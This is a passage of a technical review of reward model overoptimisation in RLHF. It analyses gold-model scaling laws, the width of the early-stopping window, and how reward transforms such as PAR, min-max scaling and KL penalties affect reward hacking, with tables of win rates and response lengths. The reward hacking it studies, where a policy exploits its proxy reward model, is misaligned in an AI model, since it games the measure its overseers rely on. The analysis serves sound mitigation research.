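|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.500 to 0.881 | 0.381 | 76 nats |
| 2 to 4 | 0.881 to 0.982 | 0.101 | 20 nats |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.016 | 3.1 nats |
| 6 to 8 | 0.998 to 0.9997 | 0.002 | 0.4 nats |

With the raw reward, the last column would be 400 nats in every row. PAR's range therefore permits a very large KL distance, but its shape gives even a light penalty some effect once the centred reward passes about 4.

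The effect on learning speed is just as large. If a policy's responses have centred rewards of −1 and 1 with equal probability, their PAR rewards differ by 0.46. With centred rewards of 4 and 6, the difference is 0.016, about 30 times smaller, and the variance is nearly 900 times smaller. If we ignore the KL penalty and measure training time from that point, Razin and colleagues' bound on it rises almost tenfold.

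This slows training more selectively than a lower learning rate, which would slow the whole run equally. Whether the slowdown comes at the right time depends on where the reward model stops being reliable. Fu and colleagues compared the preference scores with win rates from an outside judge and found that the two began to diverge once the score exceeded about 0.8. That corresponds to a centred reward of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. Raising the centred reward from 1.4 to 4 adds another 0.18 to the score, enough to offset the penalty for 36 nats of KL distance. PAR therefore leaves a substantial incentive to increase scores in the range where Fu and colleagues found them unreliable. The steeper curve $\sigma(3z)$ would reach 0.985 at a centred reward of 1.4, but it would also stop distinguishing between good responses sooner.

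The reference response also affects when learning slows. Suppose two new responses score 4 and 6. If the reference scored 4, their PAR rewards differ by 0.38. If the reference scored 0, they differ by 0.016, and PPO learns about 25 times less from the comparison, other things equal. A weak reference response can therefore end learning on a prompt while the policy's responses could still improve a lot. Using several references doesn't help on prompts where the reference model is consistently poor.

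All of this assumes that small differences in reward lead to small updates. Normalising advantages weakens that link, and normalising them separately for each prompt can remove it. Two responses with rewards of 0.982 and 0.998 then get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1.

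## Measuring the window when the true reward is known

Measuring the early-stopping window takes far more quality ratings than researchers can afford to collect from people, so much of what they know about its shape comes from experiments in which a gold reward model defines true quality.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, as a developer would train on human judgements. PPO received only the proxy's scores. The gold model could score the same responses at any point in the run, so the team could see when the proxy's scores diverged from the gold model's.

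Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise. They held out a tenth of the pairs for validation. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters and started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. They shifted the gold scores so that this starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

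The proxy is deliberately smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. With enough labels, a proxy as large as the gold model might copy it and leave the policy nothing to exploit.

### The overoptimisation curve

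As PPO raised the proxy reward, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL distance from the starting policy. They used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For PPO, this formula fitted the gold score best:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how quickly the gains from further movement shrink, and the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ determines where the gold score peaks. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes $n$ responses, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With this method, the gold score followed $d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

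The evidence is stronger for the best-of-$n$ formula than for the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL distance of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They chose the PPO formula by trying several on data they already had, though they checked that fits to the early part of a run predicted the later part. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

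Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed, so their gold scores peaked higher and later. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started better, but the two peaked at almost the same KL distance.

Gao and colleagues think $\beta$ mostly reflects the policy's text moving away from the proxy's training text. They attribute part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise in the proxy's scores. Neither coefficient represents noise in PPO's gradient, which they did not vary. Their study shows that the window exists and depends on the reward model, but it doesn't test whether variance affects the window.

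More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, while training for four passes over the same comparisons changed nothing. But the coefficients did not change as cleanly with the amount of data as with the proxy's size, and the paper gives no formula for how they depend on the amount of data.

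Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move a KL distance of $K$ and the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

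where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The largest of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Moving a distance of $K$ is roughly like choosing the best of $e^K$ responses, which gives the first limit. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data contain no information about the others. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further can't raise the bound.

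In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80% and 57%. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%, so collecting more data raises the peak only slowly. The trend held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

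These results come from best-of-$n$ sampling up to about 8 nats and from reweighting sampled responses, which approximates the optimal KL-regularised policy. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. PPO uses far more KL distance than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so $\log(pM)$ can't be used as the number of nats at which to stop a PPO run.

Later work supports the rise and fall itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of overoptimisation to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO formula to one such method, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores and a measure of the policy's own preference margin in place of $d$. The fit was accurate, which is encouraging for the formula, but a curve that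 fits equally well against another variable is weak evidence that KL distance is the quantity that matters.

### The width of the window

The curve determines the window. Setting its slope $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$ to zero gives the position of the peak, and substituting that back gives its height:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

Now measure distance relative to the peak, with $x = d/d^*$. Since $\alpha - \beta\log d^* = \beta$,

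$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = \frac{x\,d^*\,(\beta-\beta\log x)}{\beta d^*} = x\,(1-\log x).$$

Both coefficients cancel, so the gain stays within 5% of its peak from $x = 0.70$ to $x = 1.33$ for any reward model. In KL distance, which is $d^2$, this window runs from 0.49 to 1.78 times the KL distance at the peak. A 10% tolerance widens it to between 0.35 and 2.19 times. The gain falls to zero at $x = e$, where the KL distance is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

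For illustration, take $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The peak is at $d^* = 7.4$, a KL distance of 55 nats, with a gain of 0.74, and the 5% window runs from 27 to 97 nats. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.09, the peak moves to 106 nats, the gain rises to 0.93, and the window runs from 52 to 189 nats, so a 10% change in one coefficient nearly doubles the window's width. Because $d^*$ depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, the window is easy to extend, but small errors in the fit can also shift the predicted peak a lot.

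Under this law, then, the only way to widen the window in KL distance is to move the peak outward. That assumes a tolerance proportional to the gain. With a fixed tolerance $\tau$ in gold units, the curve near the peak gives a window of about

$$d^* \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\tau d^*}{\beta}}.$$

A method that halved both coefficients would halve the peak's height without moving it, but would make the window 40% wider under an absolute tolerance. The proportional tolerance is therefore safer for comparing methods.

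The fixed proportions are also partly an artefact of the formula, because its two coefficients together set the position and height of the peak and there is no third to set the width separately. The best-of-$n$ formula has the same limitation but gives different proportions. Its relative gain is $x(2-x)$, and its 5% window runs from $x = 0.78$ to $x = 1.22$. So the way a policy is optimised can change the shape of the curve as well as its scale. Gao and colleagues fitted the PPO formula to runs on an unbounded reward. A reward that saturates might produce a curve with a broader top, but testing this would require a fit to such runs.

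The same algebra yields a prediction about retraining the reward model during RLHF. Gao and colleagues suppose that developers collect new labels and train a new reward model $k$ times, that the coefficients stay the same, and that the distances covered in each round add up. The gain is then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k),$$

which moves the peak to $k\,d^*$ and multiplies its height by $k$. Four rounds would bring four times the gain of one.

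Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and pooling the preference data from all rounds helped most. But for most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Retraining reduced overoptimisation, as the formula predicts, but apparently by much less than the formula implies.

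These gold-model studies report fitted coefficients, peak scores or plots, but none appears to give the width of the window as a number. The proportions above are calculated from Gao and colleagues' fit. Nobody seems to have checked these proportions against the spread between repeated runs.

### Steps, KL distance and proxy reward

The window looks different when plotted against training time. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak comes at step 1,000, the 5% window runs from about step 700 to step 1,330. The table shows the effects of some changes to this run, using the coefficients from the example.

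| Change to the run | Window in steps | Window in KL distance | Peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 to 1,330 | 27 to 97 nats | 0.74 |
| Policy moves half as fast | 1,400 to 2,660 | 27 to 97 nats | 0.74 |
| Policy stops moving at 60 nats | About 700 onwards, with no end | 27 to 60 nats | 0.74 |
| Better reward model ($\beta = 0.09$) | 980 to 1,860 | 52 to 189 nats | 0.93 |

Every change widens the window measured in training steps, but only the better reward model produces a better policy. Saving checkpoints twice as often in the original run would give as many good ones to choose from as halving the policy's speed, with half the compute. When the policy stops moving near the peak, the benefit is more practical because it no longer matters when training ends. A saturating reward might work this way, but we can't tell from Fu and colleagues' win rates alone whether the policy stops near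 the peak or follows a better path.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold score depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given distance, an effect they compare to early stopping. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO's own restraint on how far each update moves the policy also slows the growth of KL distance, yet it appeared to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

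Later results on the penalty are mixed. Coste and colleagues combined a small penalty with an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores PPO uses conservatively, and report that this prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. The ensemble also changes the reward, so it could move the peak in a way that the penalty alone would not. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that aggressive optimisation of an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality at high KL distances. The two claims are compatible if the penalty keeps the policy from reaching those distances.

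In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the gap between optimising the gold reward and optimising the proxy depends on the mean squared error between them and on the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the same errors widen the gap more when the KL penalty is weaker. The analysis assumes the proxy's errors average out across possible proxies, so it leaves out the systematic errors that matter most for reward hacking.

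KL distance is the better axis for telling a slower run from a better one, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, not in which direction. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare optimisation methods because some changes to a policy add KL distance without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour a great deal. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) rewarded the policy for varied output instead of closeness to a reference model. Its models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached, without immediate collapse, KL distances at which the 2.8-billion-parameter model had severely overoptimised.

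That study also suggests that reward hacking can occur even when updates are small. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, reducing PPO's clipping range from the usual 0.2 or so to as little as 0.0001 did not stop the policy from drifting and eventually overoptimising. In ordinary runs with a KL penalty, successive policies stayed close together even in settings that overoptimised once the penalty was relaxed. These results are weaker evidence about the noise in updates than about their size.

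A method that reduces variance may even look worse when the window is measured by KL distance. Suppose a policy has to move 5 units in a useful direction to reach its peak, and gradient noise carries it another 5 units at right angles. Squared distances add, so it reaches the peak at $25 + 25 = 50$ nats. If a better critic halves the random movement, the peak comes at about 31 nats. The policy is as good as before, or better if the random movement was damaging its text, but the window measured in KL has probably narrowed. Best-of-$n$ sampling shows a similar pattern in real data, since both the improvement and the decline occur at much smaller KL distances than with PPO.

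The remaining option for the axis is the proxy reward, which is a natural measure of optimisation because training pushes it up. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-$n$ look much more alike when plotted against it than against KL distance, although PPO's gold score still peaked higher. But the proxy reward's units are specific to one reward model, so it can't be used to compare runs with different reward models, and a comparison of transforms has to use the score from before the transform. Its average also doesn't show whether a policy gives consistently decent responses or a few with extreme scores. In a reward collapse, the proxy reward falls back through earlier values, so the same value can correspond to both a good checkpoint and a ruined one.

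Whether a KL penalty looks harmful can depend on whether gold score is plotted against KL distance or proxy reward. At a given KL distance, Gao and colleagues' penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones and about the same gold score. The penalty therefore looks harmless on the first plot but bad on the second, because the policy needs more proxy reward to reach the same gold score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the route a policy takes during training also matters. Its method, which has no critic, discourages large policy gradients to steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, and it achieved higher win rates than a KL penalty. If the paper's explanation is right, the proxy can be more accurate for one policy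 than for another that is equally far from the reference model.

Showing that lower variance lengthens the window requires plotting gold scores against both training steps and KL distance. If runs with raw and bounded rewards follow the same curve against KL distance but the bounded run takes more steps, bounding the reward has only slowed the policy down. A higher peak gold score would be better evidence of improvement, because changing the horizontal axis doesn't change the peak's height.

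### The point where the proxy stops helping

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, measured quality against the proxy reward and looked for the reward value beyond which quality falls, which they call the proxy point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards: METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, and a classifier's score for whether the reply has the right intent, such as asking a question. In place of a gold model, they averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

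To find the proxy points, they ran PPO on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and plotted the evaluation score against that reward. Both curves rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and its highest point did not match the two separate proxy points. Training towards this joint point worked better than training towards the separate ones. The safe amount of one reward therefore depended on how much of the other the policy had earned, which is a problem when setting a separate ceiling for each.

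Their most successful method held each reward at its proxy point while keeping the policy as close as possible to the original model. When they ran it for three times the original training length, its evaluation score was more stable than ordinary PPO's. The window is long in steps because the training objective favors keeping the policy where it is.

They also moved the targets, which is the closest these studies come to measuring the window's width. With targets 10% lower, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With targets 10% higher, it passed the useful range and did worse. These results can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues' curve, on which a 10% change in $d$ reduces the gain by only about 0.5%, because the percentages refer to different things. In the runs that located the proxy point, the intent score ranged only from about 0.44 to 0.50,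 so changing the target by 10% moved it by most of that range. A tolerance on the proxy reward makes sense only relative to the gain over the starting policy, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

A proxy point can also vary between runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model and a gold model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative value. This protects the policy from overoptimisation but may stop many runs well before their peak.

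### What a gold model cannot show about people

All of these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another automatic score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the labels may not match what people want, and their design doesn't capture the resulting overoptimisation. If the gold model overrates confident padding, it will label padded responses as better, the proxy will learn to reward them, and the experiment will count the policy's padding as an improvement. The gold model is itself a reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with a chatbot's real performance.

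Gold and proxy models are also more alike than a proxy and a person. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both, and they warn that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. Errors shared by both models would make the proxy look reliable for longer than it is. This matters most near the end of the window, where the policy's text differs most from anything that either model saw in training. The gold score there may still be close to its peak when human readers would already have noticed the decline, so a window measured with a gold model probably ends too late.

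The size of this error is unknown. To measure it, people would have to rate a series of checkpoints from a run in which the gold model supplied the labels, continuing well past the peak in the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues used a gold model because such ratings are expensive.

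## Experiments that transform the reward

No single version of the paper by Fu and colleagues contains all their results. The 2025 version covers reward ceilings, KL coefficients and alternative curves. The January 2026 version compares each run's final checkpoint with its best one. A later version leaves out the best checkpoints but adds PPO runs on more base models.

### The main comparison

The January comparison uses Gemma2-2B and UltraFeedback-Binarized, a public collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. The team dropped examples with a prompt or response of 512 tokens or more, which left about 33,000 for training, and kept 256 prompts for testing. Each run lasted one epoch and produced ten checkpoints. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compared each response with one from the supervised model. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, because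 such judges tend to favour one position.

The experiments compare ordinary PPO with eight alternatives. Five are transforms described earlier: mean–standard-deviation scaling, the running clip, min-max scaling, the log-sigmoid and PAR. The other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models trained with different random seeds and learning rates. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and PPO uses only the quality output. A method the paper calls Reg penalises large scores during the reward model's training.

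Ordinary PPO is a weak baseline here. According to the 2025 version, the team tuned the settings to keep the proxy reward growing. This tuning avoids runs that stall or collapse early, but a policy whose proxy reward keeps growing is also the most likely to overoptimise.

### Final and best checkpoints

The team compared the methods on new prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that DeepSeek-V3 scored out of 10. The AlpacaEval win rates in the table are against the supervised model and are corrected for length. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on the 256 test prompts. The last column gives the average response length on AlpacaEval at the end of the epoch.

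| Method | Win rate, best checkpoint | Win rate, end of epoch | MT-Bench, best | MT-Bench, end | Length, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50.00% | 50.00% | 4.56 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Ordinary PPO | 70.48% | 0.10% | 4.94 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Mean–standard-deviation | 69.88% | 0.03% | 4.90 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Running clip | 70.55% | 0.00% | 4.92 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Min-max | 68.95% | 66.98% | 4.81 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
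| Log-sigmoid | 72.24% | 47.56% | 4.89 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 69.43% | 70.81% | 4.93 | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| WARM | 70.03% | 60.67% | 4.83 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| ODIN | 68.96% | 0.00% | 5.06 | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Reg | 69.44% | 0.00% | 4.74 | 1.45 | 1,868 |

Every method produced a good model at some point in training, with the best checkpoints winning between 68.95% and 72.24% of their comparisons. PAR's 69.43% is slightly below the average of 70.0%. On 805 prompts, a 70% win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, while the nine best checkpoints' win rates have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. Sampling error alone could produce differences of this size, so the table provides no evidence that any method raised or lowered the peak win rate.

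By the end of the epoch, five of the nine policies won almost no comparisons. The log-sigmoid finished 25 points below its best checkpoint, WARM 9 points below and min-max scaling 2 points below. PAR's final checkpoint scored 1.4 points higher than the one selected as its best, which is possible because the team selected the best checkpoint on different prompts. The difference is within sampling error.

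This contrast is the main evidence that PAR lengthens the early-stopping window without raising the peak. With a tolerance of 5 points, the final checkpoint lies inside the window only for PAR and min-max scaling; with 10 points, it also does for WARM. We can't calculate the width of any window from the table, because it has only two checkpoints from each run and doesn't show when the model first became good. Fu and colleagues report that PAR kept a relatively high win rate over time, but they don't quantify the window.

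PAR's lead over the runner-up is less certain than its lead over ordinary PPO. Fu and colleagues claim in their 2025 abstract that PAR's win rate is at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing approaches. In the January table, PAR beats min-max scaling by 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 points without it. If the two methods' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, but it is probably somewhat smaller because both methods were tested on the same prompts.

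The two benchmarks also differ on the log-sigmoid, whose AlpacaEval win rate fell from 72% to 48% while its MT-Bench score hardly changed. The other failures were obvious on both benchmarks, and their responses were at least twice as long as the supervised model's despite the length penalty. ODIN, which is designed to keep length out of the reward, ended with the longest responses.

### The score at which quality fell

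In the January version, ordinary PPO, mean–standard-deviation scaling, the running clip and the log-sigmoid began to fail when the proxy reward reached about 6. With min-max scaling and PAR, the proxy reward stayed below 6 for the whole epoch, and neither method failed.

The value of 6 is specific to this reward model, but four different training rewards led to failure at about the same proxy reward. Standardised rewards give the critic very different targets from raw ones, so if critic noise had triggered the failures, they should probably have come at different scores. A shared threshold looks more like the proxy points that Moskovitz and colleagues measured, where the reward stops being a good guide to quality. PAR may therefore have kept its policy inside the window, measured in proxy reward, without widening it.

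The loss of calibration above a preference score of about 0.8 supports this reading. It occurred with all the transforms, but PAR largely avoided the drop in win rate by keeping the preference score down. For the methods that change the reward model, the preference score predicted the win rate poorly throughout.

The threshold of 0.8 is a win rate averaged over many prompts. A policy could reach it by scoring 0.99 on three fifths of the prompts and 0.5 on the rest. Under PAR, the policy can gain almost no further reward on the prompts where it already scores 0.99. The average can therefore level off near 0.8 even though the sigmoid is still fairly steep there.

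The 2025 version tests the threshold idea more directly by putting fixed ceilings on the raw reward. Lowering the ceiling reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate in runs of up to two epochs. One of the ceilings was 5, just below the score at which the January runs failed. A ceiling removes any incentive to go above the threshold, but it doesn't bound the variance of returns.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a plain cap on the reward reduced reward hacking in methods that steer a model's output as it generates text. But the cap gave excellent responses the same reward as acceptable ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with no cap. PAR's curve still gives an excellent response a slightly higher reward than an acceptable one, so it should lose less information than a cap at the same height.

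### The weight of the KL penalty

In the same 2025 experiments, Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 while keeping the raw reward. The win rate rose and the proxy reward fell, much as they did with a lower ceiling. This makes PAR's results harder to interpret, because a transform that shrinks the reward also makes the KL penalty relatively larger.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. At a centred reward of $z$, a small increase in the score raises the PAR reward by the slope of the sigmoid times that increase. Dividing the KL coefficient by the slope gives the coefficient that would strike the same balance with the raw reward:

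$$\beta_{\text{raw}}(z) = \frac{\beta}{\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))}.$$

With $\beta = 0.005$, PAR is equivalent to training on the raw reward with a penalty coefficient of 0.02 when the policy's responses match the reference, 0.11 at a centred reward of 3, 0.28 at 4 and 0.75 at 5. Ordinary PPO keeps its coefficient at 0.005 throughout, so PAR's penalty is effectively 4 times as heavy at the start and 150 times as heavy at a centred reward of 5.

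Min-max scaling has a similar side effect. If the scores so far have covered a range of 20 points, it divides the reward by 20, which is equivalent to raising the raw-reward coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1, a value the team had already found to help. The run with min-max scaling could therefore have lasted through its first epoch even if the scaling did not make the critic more accurate.

The 2025 version has some evidence that PAR does more than this. PAR and the run with a coefficient of 0.1 reached similar proxy rewards, but PAR had the higher win rate, so it can't be equivalent to a constant coefficient of 0.1. PAR could still work through the penalty, because its equivalent coefficient changes during training. The coefficient starts at 0.02 and passes 0.1 only when the centred reward exceeds about 2.9. This lets the policy learn freely at first and penalises it strongly later, when further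 gains in the proxy reward are less trustworthy.

Comparing the runs at equal proxy reward also puts the heavier constant penalty at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues found that penalised policies needed more proxy reward than unpenalised ones to reach the same gold score, although the penalty made no difference to the gold score at a given KL distance. Plotting the runs against KL distance might therefore shrink or remove the gap between PAR and the penalised run.

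A fairer comparison would tune the KL coefficient separately for each transform. Ackermann and colleagues did similar tuning, searching at every model size for the best strength of each regularisation method they compared. A simpler control would divide the raw reward by a constant. If ordinary PPO on a quarter of the raw reward lasted nearly as long as PAR before reward hacking, the relative weight of the KL penalty would explain most of the benefit.

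### Where the curve is steepest

Fu and colleagues' second principle, besides bounding the reward, is that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The 2025 version tests this by comparing several S-shaped curves, some using the centred reward and others using the raw score without a reference.

The centred curves achieved higher win rates, as one would expect if the raw scores put some prompts on the flat part of the curve. If the starting policy already scores 3 on a prompt, an uncentred sigmoid also gives the KL penalty over five times as much weight as a centred one would.

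*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument about optimising several rewards at once. The highest achievable reward differs between prompts, and the paper argues that pushing them all towards one global bound encourages shortcuts on some of them. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score treats prompts unequally, unlike adding a constant to the objective, which would not change its gradient. If the best honest answer to a prompt scores 2, the policy could still gain three more points by exploiting the reward model before it reaches the ceiling.

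The most informative curve is the late-rising $\sigma(3(z-3))$, where $z$ is again the centred reward. It is nearly flat when the policy matches the reference, steepest at $z = 3$, and flat again above $z = 5$. Training with this curve gave lower win rates early on and led to reward hacking later.

The late-rising curve's failure shows that a bounded reward with a fixed reference is not enough. Like PAR, the curve gives rewards between 0 and 1, so the variance of the final reward is also at most 1/4. It also flattens about as much as PAR at high scores. Unlike PAR, however, it gives the strongest incentive at centred rewards between 2 and 4, where the reward model is probably already unreliable.

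The KL penalty could also explain the result. At a centred reward of 3, the penalty under the late-rising curve is equivalent to a KL coefficient of 0.0067 on the raw reward scale, about one-seventeenth of PAR's. At the start of training, the equivalent coefficient is about 13, which would account for the slow early progress.

Variance could also explain the difference. Suppose four responses have centred rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 5. PAR gives them 0.73, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.99, with a variance of 0.011. The late-rising curve gives them 0.002, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.998, with a variance of 0.226, about 20 times as large. The critic then has to predict which side of a steep slope a response will fall on. The experiment is good evidence that the position of the curve matters, but it changes the incentive, the weight of the penalty and the variance at the same time.

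### One reference or ten

Changing the number of reference responses comes closer to isolating variance. Only the noise changes, while the policy's incentive stays the same.

In the earlier example, reference rewards are equally likely to be 0 or 4. New responses that score 1 and 3 then have expected PAR rewards of 0.39 and 0.61, a difference of 0.22. With one reference, each reward has noise that the critic cannot predict at all, with a standard deviation of 0.34, larger than the difference the policy is supposed to learn from. Ten references reduce the standard deviation to 0.11.

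In the January version, Fu and colleagues trained with one to ten references per prompt and found similar proxy rewards and win rates. They present this as a way to save compute, since one reference is enough. The result also counts against the variance explanation. If PAR worked mainly by giving the critic cleaner targets, the extra noise from using only one reference should have made its results worse.

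This evidence is limited because the invented reference rewards may be more spread out than the real ones, and none of these runs lasted long enough to fail. PAR might tolerate extra noise for one epoch and still fail earlier in a longer run. Training with one reference and with ten until both policies fail would be a much stronger test and would require few resources.

A sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference at all, performed much worse than PAR with a single reference, even though it adds no sampling noise from references.

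### Variance and the pattern of failures

The transforms that failed provide another test. The table below lists their results alongside properties that might explain them. The fourth column shows the coefficient at which the raw reward would have had the same balance with the KL penalty as the transformed reward, assuming the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 20.

| Transform | Does it limit the variance of the final reward? | Does it flatten at fixed scores? | Equivalent raw-reward KL coefficient | What happened |
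|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0.005 | Failed in the first epoch |
| Mean–standard-deviation | Yes, to about 1 | No | 0.01 | Failed in the first epoch |
| Running clip | Yes, to about 4 at most | No, its limits move | 0.005 between the limits | Failed in the first epoch |
| Min-max | Yes, to 0.25 at most | No | 0.1 | Lasted one epoch but not two |
| Fixed ceiling | No, it has no lower limit | Yes, abruptly | 0.005 below the ceiling | Less hacking with a lower ceiling |
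| Log-sigmoid | No, it has no lower limit | Yes | 0.01 at its reference, 0.28 four points above | Partly failed in the first epoch |
| Late-rising sigmoid | Yes, to 0.25 at most | Yes | 0.0067 three points above the reference | Hacked late in the run |
| PAR | Yes, to 0.25 at most | Yes | 0.02 at the reference, 0.28 four points above | Lasted two epochs |

Mean–standard-deviation scaling keeps the spread of the rewards roughly constant, which prevents the growing targets that Fu and colleagues blame for the critic's poor fit. The policy still failed as badly as under ordinary PPO. This result may not rule out the variance explanation, because rescaling leaves outliers as extreme as before relative to other scores.

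That objection doesn't apply to the running clip, which limits every score to within one standard deviation of the running mean, so no single response can dominate the critic's loss. The run that used it ended with a win rate of 0.00%. The clip controls the size and shape of the reward distribution at any given moment, but its upper limit moves with the policy's scores, so it doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

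The two-epoch runs continued training with PAR, min-max scaling and WARM, the three methods that had done best on the benchmarks. Only PAR kept a high win rate throughout. Min-max scaling satisfies the return-variance theorem just as PAR does, but it is linear within its range, so raising a very high score earns as much additional reward as raising an ordinary score by the same amount. Min-max scaling delayed the failure without preventing it, as one would expect from a heavier KL penalty on an otherwise unchanged incentive.

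One version of the variance explanation is still consistent with these results. Min-max scaling, mean–standard-deviation scaling and the running clip all use running statistics, which keep shifting the critic's target, and the resulting errors might cancel out the benefit of a smaller spread. PAR avoids this because its reference is frozen. Freezing the statistics after the first few hundred updates would show whether the shifting target matters. It would also help to know how much of the variance in returns the critic explained in each run, since a policy that failed while its critic was still accurate would rule out this explanation for that run.

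Saturation against a fixed reference fits the results better, but it isn't a complete explanation either. Four points above their respective references, the log-sigmoid and PAR are almost equally flat, yet the log-sigmoid run lost a third of its peak win rate. This could be because the log-sigmoid uses the 85th percentile of the reference rewards, so it begins to flatten at a higher score than PAR. It also has no lower limit, so very bad responses produce large negative rewards that could disturb the critic.

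In the abstract they published for a 2025 conference, Fu and colleagues state the first principle as requiring the reward to be "upper bounded", which the log-sigmoid is. Other versions say only that the reward should be bounded. Running PAR with the 85th percentile as its reference, or giving the log-sigmoid a floor, would show whether the lower limit matters. If the floor made the log-sigmoid work, that would be the best evidence so far for the variance explanation, because a floor hardly changes the incentive at high scores.

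### HH-RLHF and other base models

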